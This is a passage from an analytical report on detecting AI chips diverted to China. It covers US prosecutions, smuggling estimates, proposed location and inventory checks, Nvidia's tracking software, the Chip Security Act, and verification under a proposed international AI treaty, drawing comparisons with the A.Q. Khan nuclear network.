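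The main US export rules did not regulate cloud access when Avellar and Grunewald wrote in 2026, so even perfect tracking of the hardware would not show who was using it. Cloud companies know who pays them and roughly how much computing each customer uses. The largest cloud companies are also among the largest owners of AI chips. Epoch AI lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four companies with the most computing capacity at the end of 2025. A government could deal with four firms more easily than with thousands of resellers, although smaller cloud providers in other countries may be less careful about their customers.

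Renting computing power is less attractive to someone who expects a government to intervene, because a cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, whereas a diverted chip keeps working until someone finds it.

### Power and heat, but no dust

Inspectors found uranium particles on equipment in Iran that its owners had cleaned or moved. A chip leaves no comparable residue for inspectors to sample once it has left a room.

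Running AI chips use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, for a total of up to about 14 megawatts. A site using that much power is easier to detect than a centrifuge plant. But ordinary data centres and factories use this much too, so an analyst could conclude only that the building deserved a closer look.

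The owner could also split the chips between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. A similar approach worked against Libya, where investigators noticed the purchases before the plant.

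The number of chips that matters depends on the concern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. By that definition, a single site with 5,000 H100s would count, and it would need only about 7 megawatts of power.

Unlike a centrifuge casing, a working chip can respond to signals, and some proposals for locating chips rely on this.

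### How fast a diverted chip loses its value

The retired Pakistani centrifuges that Khan sold to Iran in the 1990s used a design about 20 years old but could still enrich uranium. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium is equally useful to a bomb-maker whether old or new centrifuges produced it.

Chips age much faster than centrifuge parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s (an upgraded H100 with more memory) in the third quarter of 2024 and 127,000 a year later, as buyers moved to the newer Blackwell chips. It estimates that one B200, an early Blackwell chip, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Older chips can still be useful. Epoch puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, and a delay in the next generation can keep the current one in demand. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecast that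 Blackwell would make up 71 percent of Nvidia's high-end shipments that year.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share held by someone with 10,000 H100s would fall to about 30 percent of its original size after one year and 9 percent after two. To keep the same share, they would have to add the equivalent of 23,000 H100s in the first year, or roughly 9,000 B200s. A smuggler who wants to stay near the frontier must therefore obtain more computing capacity each year than the year before, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to detect the operation.

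The same speed leaves investigators little time. British analysts identified Libya as a probable customer almost three years after its first complete centrifuges arrived in 1997, and the seizure came three and a half years after that. A chip could have been bought, worn out and thrown away in that time. A model trained on it would still exist, because its owner can copy the model file, as members of Khan's network could copy their drawings.

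### Ten thousand chips and ten thousand centrifuges

Suppose a smuggler wants to move 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers. That takes

10,000 / 8 = 1,250 servers

Nvidia gives the weight of its own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, as about 130 kilograms, or 170 with packaging. The shipment would therefore weigh

1,250 × 130 kg ≈ 163 tonnes

or about 213 tonnes packed. The table sets this against Libya's order for 10,000 L-2 centrifuges.

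| | 10,000 AI chips | 10,000 L-2 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,250 servers | About 1 million parts |
| Weight | 163 tonnes, or 213 packed | Unknown, but SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium for its share of the parts |
| Price | About $350 million | $100 million to $200 million for Libya's whole programme, in the money of the time |
| Suppliers | One could be enough | Companies in 13 countries |
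| A tenth of the order | 1,000 working chips | Possibly nothing that works |

The chips are assumed to cost $35,000 each, including their share of the server, a price Epoch AI found to be typical in public listings.

The centrifuge order involves 800 times as many items. The piping made for Libya in South Africa alone weighed 200 tons, about as much as all the servers, and was packed in 11 containers. A large cargo aircraft could carry the servers in two or three flights. If each flight had a 5 percent chance of detection, three flights would all go undetected about 86 percent of the time.

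The choice of 10,000 is arbitrary, because a buyer could do harm with fewer centrifuges or chips. Under ideal conditions, fewer than 800 L-2s could make enough uranium for one bomb in a year, and they would require about 80,000 parts. A site with 5,000 chips would need 625 servers, so the centrifuges would still involve more than 100 times as many items.

Smugglers could order a few servers at a time through many resellers instead of sending everything at once. Each purchase would look smaller, but there would be more invoices, payments and people who knew about the scheme. The money would also be harder to hide than it was for Khan's early customers. Iran paid for its used centrifuges with two briefcases of cash, but $350 million would almost certainly have to pass through banks.

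An AI chip is easier to track than a centrifuge part until it leaves the server builder, because one company has made it, numbered it and recorded the buyer. After that it is harder to track, because it is a finished product with a large legal market. Its next owner also needs no further help from anyone an intelligence service might recruit, whereas Khan's customers needed help for years.

### Chip-making machines and centrifuges

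Lithography machines resemble centrifuges more closely than chips do. Both are used to make what governments want to control, so a diverted machine keeps adding to the supply for years. A lithography machine also needs a factory with many other specialised tools, and trained engineers to run it. The buyer depends on outsiders long after delivery, so investigators can talk to those outsiders and trace spare parts.

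Lithography machines, like centrifuges, are dual-use. Chinese chipmakers can lawfully buy many of ASML's older machines for ordinary chips, and they took 33 percent of the company's units in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It adds that some of the older DUV machines are reportedly being upgraded through the grey market. An upgraded machine may be at the location listed in its export papers and still do work the licence was meant to prevent.

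Whole EUV machines are much easier to track than centrifuge parts. ASML delivered 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, few enough for a government to keep a list of every one, and a smuggler would have trouble installing one without ASML's engineers. Kemp's argument that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help does not apply to EUV machines, since only ASML sells them.

A state that cannot buy one may try to build its own or improve the older machines it has, which would look much more like Khan's trade. It would need lenses, lasers and precision parts from specialist companies, many of which also supply other industries. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers, though most of them presumably sell nothing so sensitive. A buyer could split such an order among several countries and hide its purpose from each supplier, as Tahir did with the centrifuges. Export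 officials would then see one component at a time and would need to know the machine's design to recognise what the buyer was assembling.

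## How diverted AI chips have been found, and the tools proposed to track them

The United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Between November 2025 and October 2026, American prosecutors announced at least five cases against people accused of evading the rule. Two defendants have pleaded guilty, and no court has tested the other charges.

### Five American cases

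| Where and when announced | Alleged cargo | Alleged route | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | 1,776 H100 chips | Singapore and Hong Kong | One guilty plea, two others charged |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth at least $510 million | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man at large |
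| Georgia, March 2026 | None, because two orders for 1,250 servers fell through | Thailand | Three people charged |
| California, October 2026 | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | One man charged |

The Florida defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never handled real estate, with the help of $3.89 million wired from China. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two shipments got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. The department did not explain how investigators learned of the scheme.

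The Texas investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, concerned a businessman named Hsu and his company, Hao Global. They received more than $50 million from China and falsified shipping papers, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect a batch of chips, which then went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Three months later, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 1,776 chips. Epoch AI bases its belief that the chips reached China on the plea deal.

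The defendants in the largest case are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the three had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million were shipped to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. The buyer's alleged role was similar to that of Khan's front companies in Dubai, which posed as the final customers for goods they passed on.

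Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it that December. According to Epoch AI, BIS, the department's export-control agency, had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before the indictment, but the public accounts do not show what first made BIS suspicious. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty and will reportedly go on trial in March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account, but it does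 not prove what Liaw knew.

The Georgia case shows most clearly how a seller can spot a false customer. In October 2023, a man acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. He certified that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order. During a compliance review, he asked the seller to add two partners to the emails. The seller replied that one partner's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai buyer, and the sale collapsed. In April 2024, the same man ordered 500 servers from the same seller in the name of a second Thai company, but that sale also failed.

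The checks kept the chips out of China, but he tried again. Prosecutors did not charge him and his partners until March 2026. In its account, the department does not say whether either company reported the first order to BIS.

The California defendant owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, he and others allegedly used false paperwork between 2023 and 2024 to supply buyers that included the Chinese government. The article also reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip.

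Some of the charges carry up to 20 years in prison, but sentences may be much shorter. In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### How the cases came to light

In the public accounts, sellers became suspicious before delivery in the Georgia case, agents stopped some shipments in Florida and Texas, and the buyer in the Super Micro case attracted attention after taking delivery. The department's accounts of the Florida, New York and Georgia cases mention no informant like the Tinners, although prosecutors would have reason not to disclose one.

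A bill in Congress may make informants more common. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. The House had not yet voted on the bill when the report appeared. Rewards would suit this trade because a large order involves warehouse staff, freight agents and bookkeepers, any of whom may notice that the stated buyer never installs the chips.

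The authorities have acted faster against chip diversion than they did against Khan. The Florida and Texas charges came about a year after the shipments they describe. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the indictment. But chips wear out quickly, so a buyer who received one in 2023 may have used it for most of its useful life before anyone was charged.

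### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equal in computing power to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

It blends two calculations. The first starts with the supply side, meaning chips that left legal channels. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and the press, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for claims that may be false or shipments that may not have arrived, and increased it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The increase matters most:

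total smuggled = confirmed amount / share detected

If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually arrived, the total would be 250,000 if the known cases cover 80 percent of the trade, and 2 million if they cover 10 percent. Epoch AI used 25 percent as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but acknowledges that the evidence is not enough to determine the true share.

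Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged amount. Epoch AI's list includes the whole $2.5 billion for Super Micro, although its model allows for the possibility that only half was diverted. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap does not show where they went, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

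The second calculation starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors selling 204 to 12,000 chips each, which gives a range of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips. Narrowing that range requires other evidence.

The table compares the main estimates. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and ChinaTalk is a publication on China and technology.

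| Estimate | Period | Middle value | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, for CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
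| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for sales inside China. CNAS relied on press reports and online advertisements. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

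Epoch AI considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, but the low end of its own estimate from diversion cases is 180,000. The total is likely in the hundreds of thousands, and the upper end depends mainly on the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

### Ten ways to check where chips are

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings of each check's effectiveness and how much access it requires.

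| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for the setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Not invasive |
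| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A check is rated high if state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional brokers would all find it hard to evade. A medium-rated check has weaknesses that a sophisticated smuggler could exploit, and a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat a low-rated check used on its own. The ratings are based on judgement, not on tests of the methods.

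### Documents and inspections

In document tracing, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and compares their licences, invoices, purchase orders and end-use statements to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations match. The auditor then checks tracking data, air waybills and warehouse receipts to see whether the goods moved as declared. This works best for catching American companies that sell directly to forbidden customers. It is weak against forged papers, which appear in nearly all the recent cases, and becomes impractical once a foreign reseller owns the chips.

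Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its inventory, floor plan and shipping records, along with the names of the staff who will guide the visit. The inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers against BIS's records, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run and to verify the identity of everyone who shows them around. Their high rating evidently assumes both checks.

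Inspectors can also check a data centre by video. One method uses fixed cameras that stamp each recording with the time and place and are authenticated by a stored key. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. In the other method, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while the inspector chooses where to go and which rack to open. Faking the video is harder when staff can't predict the next request, but AI tools that generate live video make both methods less reliable than a visit in person.

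Random return requests avoid the visit altogether:

1. BIS sets up a registry of chips and their owners.
2. It draws serial numbers at random.
3. Each owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office by a recognised courier.
4. Staff check that the chip is genuine and send it back.

A chip that fails to arrive triggers an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, the replacement rate was about 0.45 percent a year.

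A few requests can reveal a large diversion. The formula for catching at least one shipment also applies here, with p as the share of chips missing, and it is more reliable because BIS chooses the serial numbers. Thirty requests would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who had diverted 1,000 of 10,000 chips, but only a 26 percent chance if 100 were missing. BIS would also need the registry first, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

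### Measuring distance with a signal

Delay-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The system has three parts. The manufacturer updates the chip's software so that the chip can prove its identity with a secret key. It also sets up landmark servers, trusted computers at known places. A landmark then sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only that chip could have produced. The landmark measures how long the exchange took. The longest possible distance to the chip is

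distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a chip is licensed for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets an answer from it in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the answer would take about 17 milliseconds.

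The bound can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so an answer that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. An owner can make a chip look farther away by slowing its answers, but this only makes the chip fail the test. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that fast private lines could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This could fool systems that estimate distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not the bound, which is based on the speed of light. An adversary who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements. Dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries, and a registry of where each chip should be, would reduce these problems.

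The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100 chips.

A location check works only if the chip is installed, switched on and connected. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China before anyone installed them, so a check would have received no response. A missing response does not prove diversion, because a chip in a warehouse or a disconnected data centre would not respond either. The check would be much more useful if buyers had to connect each chip by a deadline and BIS followed up on those that did not respond, with an inspection or a return request. Chips that had already reached China would remain there, but the buyer could not easily order more.

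### Checking the customer

The remaining checks concern who is buying the chips and what for. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to identify the customer's owners, directors and data-centre addresses, and to compare the names with American sanctions and export-control lists. Commercial databases can search for hidden links between companies, but the results depend on the quality of the underlying records. The exporter would file a signed statement with BIS, and software would flag any large customer without one. Another check compares the customer's stated use with its normal business, so a property company ordering AI chips would stand out. A smuggler can avoid this by setting up a company with a suitable name and website.

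Cloud companies could report how much computing each customer uses, calculated by multiplying the peak speed of a chip by the number of chips, the time they ran and the share of their capacity used. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at half capacity, would do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A customer could divide the work among several providers, so the providers would have to share their figures.

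The United States began to restrict such access in November 2026, when the Commerce Department said it would limit shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which Chinese companies had used to rent computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, calls the rule a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off clusters large enough to train advanced models. This will make customer checks at cloud companies more important.

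### Who would do the checking

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and it polices exports of many dual-use goods besides chips. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully cover the shortfall. Prosecutors say servers worth more than the requested amount went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

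They would therefore leave most of the routine work to exporters and private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet. Exporters that hire their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, so BIS would still need enough staff to check the auditors' work. Delay-based checks suit an understaffed agency best, because they run automatically and officials need to look only at the exceptions.

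### Nvidia's software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as software that customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. BIS can use the results in its inspections, and Nvidia will also inspect equipment after delivery.

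The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That equals about 3 percent of the chips Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in the first nine months of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer who refuses. The rule would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but it may not reach a front company that claims to be buying servers for its own use.

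### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the House bill in March 2026. Supporters cited a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

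The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion. The bill does not prescribe the technology, so a delay-based system would be one way to comply.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put it in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed one every year for half a century, which makes the Act likely to become law.

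### Nvidia's objections

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer responded at the time by citing reports of H100s sold openly in Shenzhen and fraud charges in Singapore. The guilty pleas since then have made Huang's claim untenable.

That November, Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that data centres are so large and complex that building one from smuggled chips is difficult and risky. He added that Nvidia does not repair restricted products, according to Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. The lack of support probably makes smuggled chips less useful, but Epoch AI found that they can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so buyers evidently think they can manage without it. Rizzo also said that Nvidia's controls tracked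 all sales, including second-hand ones. That is hard to reconcile with the gap in Megaspeed's inventory, unless Nvidia knows where the missing chips are.

An industry group that included Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia weakened this argument by making its own tracking software compulsory for some customers. The objection still has some merit, because the software has mostly run on the machines of customers who accepted it. Nobody has shown publicly how well it works against owners who try to defeat it, and a legal requirement would apply to them too. Tracking would also add to chipmakers' costs, although the published estimates for landmark servers are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

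### China's position

China's main public argument is that the export controls, which tracking would enforce, have only strengthened its own AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. The growth of Chinese chipmakers lends this some support. Chinese authorities have allegedly told domestic technology companies to stop using foreign AI chips. In 2025 China restricted imports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, after Washington allowed sales to resume.

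Chinese buyers still pay a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that domestic chips are worse or scarcer. Export controls may push a country to develop its own chips over several years while leaving its companies short in the meantime. Tracking would make the shortage worse, and would probably also give China more reason to replace American chips.

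## What supply-chain tracking could do in an AI agreement between states

American export rules are meant to keep chips away from China, so China has no reason to help enforce them. Some researchers have proposed an agreement under which the United States, China and other countries would limit their own AI development and check one another. Chip tracking would then have to give each government confidence that a rival state, with its own intelligence service and perhaps its own chip factories, has no secret AI project.

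### What the proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart wrote their proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on fooling inspectors. Their basic plan needs no new technology. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list the chips inside. Inspectors would check a random sample and install cameras, and a registry would record every change of owner. New chips would enter the registry at the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

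Baker and colleagues say governments would have to verify that declared work on AI chips is what its owner claims, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. The researchers propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Logs of what each chip did | The other side may not trust the manufacturer |
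| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | A check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
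| National intelligence | Informants, hacking, intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance, and that using several would guard against the failure of any one. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. Real layers would be less independent, because a state that staffs a secret project with loyal people weakens the last three at once. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress, so an early agreement would rely on people and intelligence, as the investigation of Khan's network did.

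Supply-chain records are most useful for finding hidden chips, because a device fitted to a known chip cannot reveal one that nobody has declared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a global chip registry, checks on buyers and a record of each chip's handlers. It takes most of its mechanisms from MIRI's work, so its similarity to MIRI's proposals is not independent support for the idea.

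### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for MIRI in November 2025. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The main rules on chips are:

- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.
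- Within 120 days, each country must submit a register of these clusters with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and an international technical body must approve the move.
- Inspectors follow new chips from fabrication to installation. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
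- A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

The limit of 16 chips comes from arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The time needed to reach the banned level is therefore

time = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵) seconds

Sixteen chips would need about two years, and 1,000 chips would need about 12 days. A thousand H100s fit into 125 servers, which weigh about 16 tonnes in total.

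The table gives the cluster sizes, in H100 equivalents, for which Scher and colleagues rate each search method as very useful. They considered sizes from 16 to 100,000. "None" means they rate the method as somewhat useful at best. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has run such a search.

| Method | A government searching its own territory | Other countries checking that government |
|---|---|---|
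| Sales records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity use | None | 10,000 and above |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | 16 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None |

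Sales records help outsiders because even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Black-market monitoring would cover smugglers, informal resellers and repair shops. Repair shops may be especially revealing because Nvidia does not repair restricted products, so owners of smuggled chips have to go elsewhere.

In a sting, police would pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, much as an American undercover agent did in 2009 with a man accused of buying steel for Iran. Scher and colleagues would use stings mainly at home, because a sting abroad would raise sovereignty questions. They do not expect stings to catch a government's own project.

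### What the proposals take from nuclear history

Scher and colleagues give precedents for each article of their draft agreement. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile factories. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. They note that precedents show governments can carry out a measure but do not guarantee that it will work.

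In most of these precedents, states had agreed to inspections of what they declared. Khan's customers were hiding their purchases, so the case is a better guide to cheating. The table separates the lessons in the proposals from those only inferred from the Khan case.

| Lesson | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can watch declared sites continuously | Scher and colleagues, from the IAEA |
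| Inspectors can monitor a complicated supply chain | Scher and colleagues, from the IAEA |
| States' intelligence can lead to an inspection | Scher and colleagues, from Iran and North Korea |
| Governments should treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear materials | Scher and Thiergart |
| An intelligence report needs physical evidence to convince other countries | Inference from the BBC China and Libya's UF6 |
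| A country that buys abroad exposes itself to foreign informants | Inference from the Tinners |
| Checking even a cooperative state's declaration can take years | Inference from Libya |

### Turning secret intelligence into shared evidence

British analysts concluded in April 2000 that Libya was probably Khan's customer. As far as the public record shows, IAEA inspectors had no comparable information until Libya came forward in December 2003. Secrecy protected the informants, and Britain and the United States did not need anyone else's agreement to divert a ship whose owner was willing to help.

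An agreement between rivals could not work this way, because neither Beijing nor Washington would accept an accusation from the other that it could not check. When American officials blamed North Korea in 2005 for supplying Libya's UF6, for example, they did not give the IAEA their plutonium results, and the agency did not reach a similar conclusion until 2011.

Under the draft treaty, inquiries would start from intelligence, and inspectors would collect the evidence. A government would pass its suspicions to the technical body or request a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. If the treaty's council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

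If inspectors found a chip at an undeclared site, it would be good evidence, because every government could compare its serial number with the maker's records. The accusing government would not have to reveal how it knew where to look. Similarly, SCOPE's logo on the seized boxes let the CIA and MI6 approach the Malaysian police without revealing their sources.

The 24-hour limit matters more for chips than it did for uranium. At Iran's Kalaye workshop, enriched particles survived months of delay and a renovation. A few lorries could carry away a thousand chips and would leave no such trace, so watching the exits might matter more than the inspection itself.

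The council's voting rule is a serious weakness. The council could order an inspection only if both of its first members, the United States and China, agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Baker and colleagues note that other governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But they would still have no physical evidence. The North Korean precedent that Scher and colleagues cite has the same limitation. Foreign intelligence led the IAEA to demand a special inspection, but North Korea refused.

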